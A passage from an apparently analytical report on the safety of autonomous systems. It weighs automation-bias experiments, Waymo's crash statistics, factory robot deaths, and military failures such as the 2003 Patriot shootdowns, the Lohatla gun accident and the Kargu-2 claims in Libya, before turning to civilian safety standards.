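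Participants reversed wrong answers more often than right ones, which suggests they were not following the robot blindly. If they had reversed both equally often, their accuracy would have fallen to about 46%. They were also more likely to keep an answer they felt confident about. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real military targeting, and participants never learned whether their earlier answers had been correct. The results are better evidence about people who are unsure of what they saw than about trained analysts who can check an image again.

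### Experiments with military personnel

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

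Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the researchers said an adviser had been tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials with an extensively tested adviser and in 4.6% with one still in testing. The public changed their answers at almost the same rate in both cases.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure may exaggerate their distrust. The analysis of cadets covers 516 trials, close to the 524 expected if it included every easier round with AI advice. In many of those rounds, the advice would have matched the cadet's first answer, so a cadet who was already right and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

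The experiment also tested only one kind of automation bias, in which people follow a wrong recommendation. It could not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning, which matters more for someone supervising a robot that mostly works by itself.

Israeli military personnel showed more distrust than overtrust in a more realistic test, which used a detailed replica of an AI system that supports targeting decisions (*Black Box Warfare*, 2026). According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), two experiments with 2,015 participants found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. An essay published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which appears to describe the same research, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence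 officers than from an AI system. Its author argues that people often claim without evidence that automation bias occurs in targeting.

Reluctance to approve a strike may protect civilians, but it isn't necessarily good judgement. If the human officers' information was no more accurate than the machine's, participants may have trusted the wrong source too readily. Distrust of a machine can also lead directly to deaths. Kahn and colleagues say that the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified the Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected its output.

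Whether a supervisor helps depends on how often she corrects the machine's errors and how often she overrules it when it is right. If a machine makes one error in 1,000 decisions, a supervisor who catches 90% of its errors but wrongly overrules 1% of its correct decisions would prevent about one error and introduce ten. This could still be worthwhile if the machine's errors kill people and hers only delay a delivery. An operator who can veto a weapon's attacks but cannot order them will mostly err by letting targets escape, though in air defence a mistaken veto may let a missile through.

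### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process can add to its operators' problems instead of removing them. Designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when something unusual happens. But people are bad at watching a process in which almost nothing changes, and operators who rarely control a plant lose the skill they need when it behaves abnormally. The better the automation works, the less practice they get, so the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training.

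The driving experiments support her argument about attention. Drivers who were holding a device or had their eyes closed responded more slowly, and drivers are more likely to do both in a car that rarely needs help. The 1-second improvement at the second take-over is consistent with her claim about practice, although drivers may have responded faster because they expected another alarm. Evidence on advice also supports her argument. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

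Bainbridge argues that operators are badly placed to judge the machine. They could err by trusting it too much or too little, so the distrust among Israeli personnel is consistent with her argument. It is also evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends. Her claim that skills decay remains largely untested by these experiments, because decay may take months or years. Zhang and colleagues could not even compare short and long periods of automated driving, because many studies did not report how long the periods lasted.

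### Training, interfaces and a slower tempo

Defenders of human supervision reply that these weaknesses can be fixed. Cadets made fewer errors than civilians of a similar age, and drivers improved after a single take-over. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in military decisions and AI may explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge they have not shown this. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, when AI tools were much more familiar. A stronger experiment would randomly assign some cadets to the training and test everyone several months later.

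Better interfaces help with some parts of the problem. Sounds and vibrations get a driver's attention faster than a dashboard light. In *Black Box Warfare*, features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced algorithm aversion. That would be an improvement only if people accepted more good recommendations without also accepting more bad ones. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. They favour designs that make people check the machine's output independently. This takes time, so it is better suited to planning a strike than to defending against an incoming missile.

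Slowing down is the most dependable remedy, because it gives people time to understand the situation and react. Zhang and colleagues recommend sensors that detect hazards further ahead, to warn drivers earlier. To give a 10-second warning, a car travelling at 15 metres per second must detect a problem 150 metres away, but at 5 metres per second it needs only 50. The ICRC similarly suggests that weapon systems always alert the operator and leave enough time to intervene before they attack. A loitering munition could circle while someone examined its proposed target, if its communications link worked and its fuel lasted.

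However, armies often adopt AI to go faster. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, an AI targeting aid, in the war against Iran to get commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days. A commander could spend the time saved on checking each target more carefully or on attacking more targets. In air defence, the attacker largely sets the pace, so the most useful human decision may come before the engagement, when someone chooses whether to switch on the automatic mode and which part of the sky it covers.

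## The safety record of civilian robots

The longest safety record for civilian robots comes from factories, where American companies began using them in the early 1960s. Most factory robots have repeated programmed movements inside a cage, making few decisions and rarely coming near people. Driverless cars, by contrast, are constantly among the public and have to work out how to avoid hitting people. Comparing the two helps show how much of a good safety record is due to the robot and how much to its surroundings.

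### Factories and warehouses

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths. The federal census of fatal work injuries has no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then checked each match by hand. Thirty-five of the victims were men, and 32 of the deaths happened in manufacturing. Only seven cases involved mobile robots. In 32 cases, the robot made contact with the victim while moving under its own power.

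At least 24 people died during maintenance, often while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In 1984, the arm of a die-casting robot struck a worker who had entered its cell without shutting off the power. A cage protects people outside it, but someone has to go in when the robot jams. Layne therefore recommends shutting off all power and locking the switch before anyone starts maintenance.

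Deaths stayed at about 1.6 a year while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. This suggests that each robot became less dangerous, but Layne had no figures for the hours people spent near robots, so he could not calculate a death rate. The count also depends on what qualifies as a robot. His institute, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), had earlier identified 61 deaths in the shorter period from 1992 to 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017).

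Injuries are more common than deaths, though records of them are less detailed. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* examined 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. All but 14 happened in manufacturing.

Collaborative robots share a workspace with people, often without a cage, so their safety depends more on detecting contact and stopping. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (2026) describes German experiments in which a lightweight arm holding sharp tools struck lamb tissue and artificial skin. The tools penetrated deeply when collision detection was switched off. Such experiments can show how severe an injury might be, but not how often workers are injured.

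NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* explains that worker injury data systems lack detailed information on how robot incidents happened. If a warehouse with robots reports more injuries than one without, the cause could be robot collisions, or people lifting boxes faster to keep up.

### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars operate in a much less controlled environment, but their crashes are better documented. Waymo's own peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), compared the crash rates of human drivers with those of Waymo's cars over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

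By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes its crash rates per million miles and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
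| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The figures in the last row imply about three crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three is about 0.6 to 8.8, so if the benchmark is right, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%.

The benchmark comes from police crash reports and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo excludes freeways and, because crash rates vary within a city, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts vehicles in crashes, so a collision between two human-driven cars counts twice. This is fair because the human mileage total includes both cars' miles.

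The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 and the reduction from 82% to about 74%, so the correction accounts for only a small part of the difference.

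Waymo, by contrast, has to report even minor collisions. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites federal records of 797 Waymo crashes in six months. Many of these were minor bumps. In 41% of the crashes Waymo has reported, excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour.

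### Independent checks and criticism

The best independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged that a reasonable person might have reported 22% of them to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes while driving with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. That rate was 68% below the rate for human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

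The reduction varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure was based on only two crashes. The sample was also too small to show whether cyclists were safer, since just three of the crashes involved them. The judgements were subjective, but the researchers were independent of Waymo and counted doubtful cases against it.

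*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment. The second comparison is evidence against some critics' argument that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average car on the road mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

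Teoh and colleagues point out that about half of the Waymo cars in their crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars do not explain most of the reduction in injury crashes.

The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo argues that the average driver is the right comparison for measuring its effect on road safety today, and that nobody has good figures for how far sober, attentive people drive. Its record therefore supports the claim that its cars are safer than the average human driver, but doesn't show that they are safer than a careful one.

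Injuries can rise even when the crash rate per mile falls, if people travel further by car. Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) reports that San Francisco had 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025. These city-wide totals are weak evidence of Waymo's effect, because its cars do only a small part of the driving. But the article also quotes the journalist David Zipper, who warns that robotaxis may create extra trips or draw people away from public transport.

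Waymo answers that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel the benefit, but this assumes that its cars replace human driving. At Waymo's published rates, a robotaxi has about 18% of the injury-crash risk per mile of a human-driven car. Injury crashes therefore fall only if more than about 18 of every 100 robotaxi miles, including those driven empty, replace human-driven miles. Injuries could rise if most passengers would otherwise have taken the train.

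### Why deaths are hard to compare

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate, saying its cars have not driven far enough for the result to be statistically significant. Its mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?*, an opinion piece defending robotaxis, reports two fatal crashes in 220 million miles. Neither of the people who died was riding in the Waymo.

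At the 2013 national rate, human driving would lead to about 2.4 deaths over that distance. A count of two is consistent with a true average of anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's death rate could be anywhere from a tenth of the human rate to three times the human rate. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, which makes it a poor benchmark for city streets.

City Journal was responding to a report from a transportation research programme and Open Plans, a New York advocacy group. The report claimed that Waymo has a significantly higher rate of crashes causing death or serious injury than New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars. Waymo had three such crashes in 220 million miles, while the New York vehicles had 16 in 1.75 billion. The rates are about 1.4 and 0.9 per 100 million miles, but their confidence intervals overlap, so they do not establish which is more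 dangerous. For injury crashes of any severity, which are common enough to compare, Waymo's rate was 0.71 per million miles, compared with 2.15 for the New York vehicles.

### The Uber and Cruise crashes

Two crashes involving other companies show how several failures can combine. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road at night. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her several seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her and did not predict her path correctly. Uber relied on the safety driver to handle emergencies, but the driver was looking at her phone. The investigators also criticised Uber's weak oversight of its drivers.

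In San Francisco in 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, but still hit her. Its software then misidentified the collision as a side impact and steered towards the kerb, dragging her underneath. Pulling over usually brings a car to a safe state, but the software must first establish that nobody is under it. Cruise's first report to NHTSA did not mention the dragging.

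Stopping in the wrong place can also cause a crash. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, and most of the 78 crashes appeared to be other drivers' fault. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were usually too cautious.

In one case, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway outside its operational design domain, where it stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV driving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touches its car, because police data also do not count vehicles that made no contact. The same rule applies to both sides of the comparison, but it can leave out harm that a badly placed robot causes to others.

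### School buses and recalls

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo self-driving car drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin then documented 19 violations, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). In one, a student was still in the road. Waymo said nobody had been injured, so its injury statistics would not have shown the problem.

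The cause was partly a conflict between two requirements. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that its cars were designed not to obstruct buses. A car could stop for a school bus and then drive on to avoid obstructing it. The recall covered software starting with an August 2025 release, which suggests that an update introduced the fault.

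Waymo finished updating its cars in November and recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December. The recall was a software update, so the cars stayed on the road. The company said its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, but the Austin school district reported at least five violations after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

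Human assistance did not always help. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers were breaking the law too.

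The same article covers a crash near a school in Santa Monica, where a child ran into the road between queued vehicles. A Waymo travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit her, causing minor injuries.

NHTSA later opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the school-bus incidents under review happened after Waymo had completed the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but citations record only the violations that someone catches. Testing the claim that Waymo's cars do better than human drivers would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered.

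### Delivery robots and humanoids

Most of the evidence about delivery robots and humanoids comes from individual incidents. In one video from 2025, a humanoid hanging from a stand suddenly thrashed its arms and legs while two people stood nearby. In another, a pavement delivery robot collided with a man on a mobility scooter. Such videos show that these failures can happen, but not how often they do.

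Calculating a failure rate requires a reasonably complete count of incidents and a measure of exposure, such as kilometres travelled or hours spent near people. No public data provide both for these robots. Ten reported collisions could mean that a delivery robot is dangerous, or only that a large fleet has covered millions of kilometres.

### New places and new operators

Waymo's results are some evidence that a system can keep a good safety record when it moves to a new place. Across five cities, its injury-crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. But the company chose these cities, expanded its service gradually and investigated its crashes. None of them gets much snow, and the comparison excludes freeways, so the results are little evidence of how safe its cars would be in heavy snow or on freeways.

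A safety record is also specific to one operator. Cruise and Waymo drove in San Francisco during the same period, but Waymo's results there could not have shown how Cruise's software would respond to a person under the car. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a comparable rate for Cruise because only Waymo published the necessary mileage. They warn that their findings may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo has not operated.

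Regulators therefore need to keep checking as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that current data collection isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion. Reading crash reports by hand, as his researchers did, will become impractical. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring every company to report its mileage by month, location and whether a human was supervising. With those figures, regulators could see whether a company's crash rate had risen after it entered a new city or updated its software.

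## Failures of autonomous weapons and military vehicles

Waymo publishes mileage and crash rates for its cars, but armed forces do not publish similar figures for their autonomous weapons. Outsiders learn about failures mostly from inquiries into a few accidents and from journalists' reports of tests that went wrong. The best inquiries explain in detail how a failure happened, but none of these sources shows how often failures happen.

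### What armed forces use

The best-known survey is *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Writers usually cite it for its count of 154 systems with autonomy in targeting, of which 49 were autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition. In the rest, software helped with tasks such as tracking a target, but a person decided whether to attack. The survey counted each type of system once, even if it had hundreds of launchers.

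SIPRI discusses five groups of weapons: air defence systems, active protection systems that destroy rockets before they hit a vehicle, robotic sentry guns, guided munitions and loitering munitions. The risk to bystanders differs between them because few things look like a rocket approaching a tank at high speed, whereas a loitering munition may search an area full of civilian vehicles.

The counts are nine years old, and more countries now make such weapons. According to *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022), a report by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, the leading producers used to be mainly in the United States, Western Europe, South Korea and Israel, but companies in China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe have become more prominent.

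The war in Ukraine has also made partial autonomy common. On some attack drones, the pilot picks a target on a video screen and the software tracks it, so the drone can complete its attack even if jamming cuts the link. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon system in the strict sense, because a person chose the target. But once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack if a child appears or the software switches from tracking a lorry to tracking a passing car. Other drones can search for targets by themselves, and someone on the ground would struggle to tell the two kinds apart.

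### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and launches interceptor missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) presents the British inquiry's findings. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radar) flying straight at the battery. The battery signalled the aircraft to identify itself and received no reply. The battery's crew then launched a missile in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

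Several safeguards should have prevented this.

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Criteria for classifying radar tracks | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them |
| Encrypted identification signal | The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the crew did not know |
| Unencrypted identification signal | The battery did not have the codes loaded |
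| Contact with headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
| Planned route back to base | The planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries |
| The crew's judgement | Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system |

These failures were connected. The missing communications equipment left the crew without a wider picture of the airspace, and the inquiry thought it might also have made the unencrypted codes harder to obtain. Most of the other weaknesses existed before the Tornado took off, which left the aircraft dependent on its encrypted signal. The inquiry concluded that a reply would have prevented the attack.

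The transponder passed a test by ground crew before the engines started, and the navigator checked its switches during the flight. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the mission. The crew had a procedure for returning without a working transponder, but they could use it only if they knew about the fault.

The inquiry listed the battery's "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The crew made the final decision to fire. According to the inquiry, they had about a minute to decide, and the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report, gives the decision time as less than ten seconds, but mentions it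 only in passing. The inquiry's figure is better supported because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements. In a minute, the crew could have looked for reasons to doubt the computer, but their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

The F/A-18 was shot down less than two weeks later, after the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre all made the same mistake. Three groups of operators add little protection if they all rely on similar information from the same type of system. Separately written programs can share an error in a similar way.

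The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined both shootdowns. It found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software. That would make sense during a heavy missile attack, when a crew has no time to consider each target. In Iraq, however, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to cause two shootdowns.

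The board was also puzzled that nobody had fixed the encrypted identification system, which had performed poorly in many earlier exercises. US Central Command had focused more on the individual aircraft. Its investigators attributed the misidentification of the Tornado to a transponder failure, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The transponder did fail, but this does not explain why one failed transponder could lead to an attack.

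Hawley traces the causes back to Patriot's development and crew training. Earlier tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully correct the problem and crews did not learn about it in training. The developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, and nobody tested that assumption. The Army also said, in a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had weakened. This supports Bainbridge's argument about skill loss, although it is the Army's judgement and not a measurement.

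Hawley's team based its account on inquiry documents, interviews and observation of training. His laboratory had an interest in showing that human factors mattered, but he also criticises specialists in his own field for missing the problem for 20 years. The team later watched a test of software meant to fix the faults found in Iraq. Mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still too frequent in the test, and the crews' training was again inadequate.

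In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down another US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* also describes a near miss with a second jet and attributes the events to many problems, some systemic. The ship used a different air defence system from Patriot, so correcting one weapon's software would not have removed the risk.

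### The anti-aircraft gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 others during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa. Eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, firing at targets on the ground. The gun at the right end jammed and technicians repaired it. When it resumed firing, it swung left and fired along the line.

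The gun could aim and fire at aircraft automatically, and some journalists soon suspected its computer. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) asked in its subheading whether a software glitch was to blame. Some of the suspicion came from Richard Young, the head of a defence electronics company, who told the South African technology news site ITWeb that he had seen one of these guns go out of control several times during trials in the 1990s. He did not believe the cause could be purely mechanical. But he was recalling events from a decade earlier, and investigators had not yet reported on the accident. Engadget quoted a specialist from the military publisher Jane's who thought a mechanical failure was more likely.

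The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that all eight guns had been set to manual, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). In that mode, the crew aims the gun and clamps it so that it cannot turn, whereas in electric mode the gun moves freely and a computer keeps it within set boundaries. If the minister was right, the computer was neither aiming the guns nor limiting their movement.

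A military board of inquiry found that a connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that ten of South Africa's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The police agreed that the cause was mechanical. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the investigators ruled out a software fault and human negligence.

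The damaged pins are strong evidence for the mechanical explanation because they were a physical defect in about a fifth of the guns. It is less clear that nobody was negligent. Young later argued that the gun's end-stops must have been missing, since they would have physically prevented it from turning too far and cut its power. This argument does not depend on his earlier theory about software, because end-stops protect people whatever makes a gun swing.

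Some details remain uncertain. The minister first said that the gun fired 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second, but each barrel of this type fires only about nine shots a second. Engelbrecht reports eight shells in two seconds, which is possible. The full report might have settled these details, but the government did not release it when the inquiry ended. Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report* describes an opposition politician still asking for it under a later defence minister.

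The accident therefore suggests that an automated weapon can kill people through an ordinary mechanical fault, which no analysis of its targeting software would reveal. It is poor evidence about autonomous weapons, even though the gun could operate autonomously.

### Test failures in 2025

The US Navy had trouble with several kinds of drone boat in 2025. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) revealed that in May, when the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats, more than a dozen rejected their instructions and automatically idled. They were running Lattice, autonomy software from the American defence company Anduril. According to Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post that relays the newspaper's account, crews spent the night towing the boats ashore and finished at 9 a.m. Sailors complained in a follow-up report that company representatives had misguided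 the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

In June, a boat built by BlackSea Technologies accelerated unexpectedly while another vessel was towing it. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* attributes this to a command a person sent by accident. Reuters reports that the captain of the support boat was thrown into the water.

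In July, a boat stalled during another test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second boat hit the stalled one and vaulted over its deck. The stalled boat appears to have been a Corsair from Saronic, and the other a BlackSea boat. The Pentagon's innovation unit paused some of its work after the collision, according to Jeans's Reuters report.

In May, stopping was supposed to make the boats safe, but more than a dozen motionless boats became a hazard to other vessels. In July, a stationary boat was safe only if the boats around it could detect and avoid it. Testing one boat alone would have missed both problems. If the person's command alone caused the June incident, it would not count as a failure of autonomy, although a better design might have ignored a command to accelerate while the boat was under tow.

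Two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed during US Air Force tests in November, and its Ghost reconnaissance drone had trouble with Russian jamming in Ukraine, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. DroneXL (2025) reports that a Ghost X failed during a US Army exercise. Anduril blamed a rotor malfunction and said it had fixed the fault. An Army officer said the drone still needed better power management in extreme cold.

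The admission in the Wall Street Journal's headline is a fair defence of a prototype, but a weaker one of equipment that customers already use. Tests are supposed to find faults, and a company that tests only in calm water will report fewer failures than one that tests in difficult conditions. But Anduril sent about 100 Altius drones to Ukraine in 2023, and in March 2025, eight months before the crashes, Britain announced a £30 million contract to send more. Taiwan's army told Reuters that it had received 131 Anduril drones in 2025.

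The Navy has since reported better results. *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (NAVAIR, 2026) describes a successful demonstration in December 2025 in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft coordinated with each other. NAVAIR develops the Navy's aircraft, so this is the developer's own account. The event was also planned, and conditions would be harder against an enemy.

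### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2021, newspapers around the world reported that, for the first time, a drone might have hunted down and killed people without human control. The reports were based on a short passage by the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya about fighting in 2020. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft or lethal autonomous weapons, such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had hunted down and attacked retreating forces and supply convoys. It added that operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data connection.

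The Kargu-2 is a small loitering munition with four rotors. The panel's account is good evidence that these drones were in Libya, but it does not identify a particular attack in which one chose its own target, and its use of the word "or" leaves open which weapons hit the convoys. A drone programmed so that it can attack without a connection may not have done so, and a person may already have selected the target. The panel did not report that a Kargu-2 killed anyone while operating autonomously. The chief executive of STM, the drone's maker, later said that it could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had a commercial reason to say this, so his statement does not settle the matter.

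Better evidence would include the drone's settings and flight log, a recording of its video, and testimony from the person who launched it. Wreckage and eyewitnesses could show that a Kargu-2 hit a lorry, but the impact would look the same whether a pilot or the software had chosen the lorry. An autonomous attack may have taken place, but nobody has publicly shown that one did.

### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate

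As with delivery robots, outsiders have neither a full count of failures nor a measure of how much these systems are used. Governments keep many investigations secret. For example, the full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified, and only a summary is public. Governments also have good reason to hide how often they use a weapon and in which mode, because an enemy could exploit that information.

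Even with good figures, a weapon's error rate depends heavily on how its use is measured. US Patriot units fired on 11 targets in Iraq, two of which were friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were mistakes. With so few engagements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. Measured against the 41,000 coalition sorties, the same two mistakes amount to about one in 20,000, which is the risk to an average coalition flight. Neither rate could be used to predict Patriot's error rate in a war with more enemy missiles and fewer friendly aircraft.

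People can also disagree about which events to count. A Patriot crew launched the missile at the Tornado, the gun at Lohatla was apparently in manual mode, and nobody has established who or what chose the Kargu-2's targets. A strict count of confirmed mistakes by weapons acting entirely on their own would therefore exclude all three cases. Even a count of zero would not show that such weapons are safe without data on how often armies used them. A broader count that also covers errors in which software misled a person would include the Tornado, but it would measure the crew's performance as well as the machine's.

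Harm to civilians is probably the largest gap. The Tornado inquiry had wreckage, a data recorder, access to the American witnesses and two governments that wanted an explanation. When an army's munition hits a family's car in contested territory, investigators may be unable to reach the site, and the army may never learn who was inside the car. If an army knew of two mistaken strikes in 1,000 attacks but had discovered only one mistake in ten, its real error rate would be 2%, not 0.2%. To estimate how many mistakes it had missed, it would have to investigate a sample of the attacks it believed went well.

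## What civilian safety standards require and omit

Armed forces publish little about how their weapons fail, but anyone can buy the standards that makers of civilian robots follow. These standards set out what a maker should show before a robot is put into use. Many were written when robots repeated programmed movements inside cages. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues concluded in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) that most standards had little or nothing on autonomy and uncertainty. Newer documents cover both, but mainly for cars.

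### Standards, certificates and laws

A standard is a document, usually written by a panel of experts, that explains how to show that a product complies with the rules. Fisher and colleagues distinguish standards from regulations, which an authority imposes, and from certification, in which an independent body checks a product against those regulations. Testing firms also certify products against standards alone. The maker of a delivery robot may ignore all the standards for such machines unless a law or contract requires compliance.

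Safety standards are not law, but customers and regulators often require companies to meet them. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that companies have to comply once either group demands certification. Laws can also lead manufacturers to standards indirectly. Australian workplace law requires employers to control risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and Devitt and colleagues explain that this directs engineers to the latest standards.

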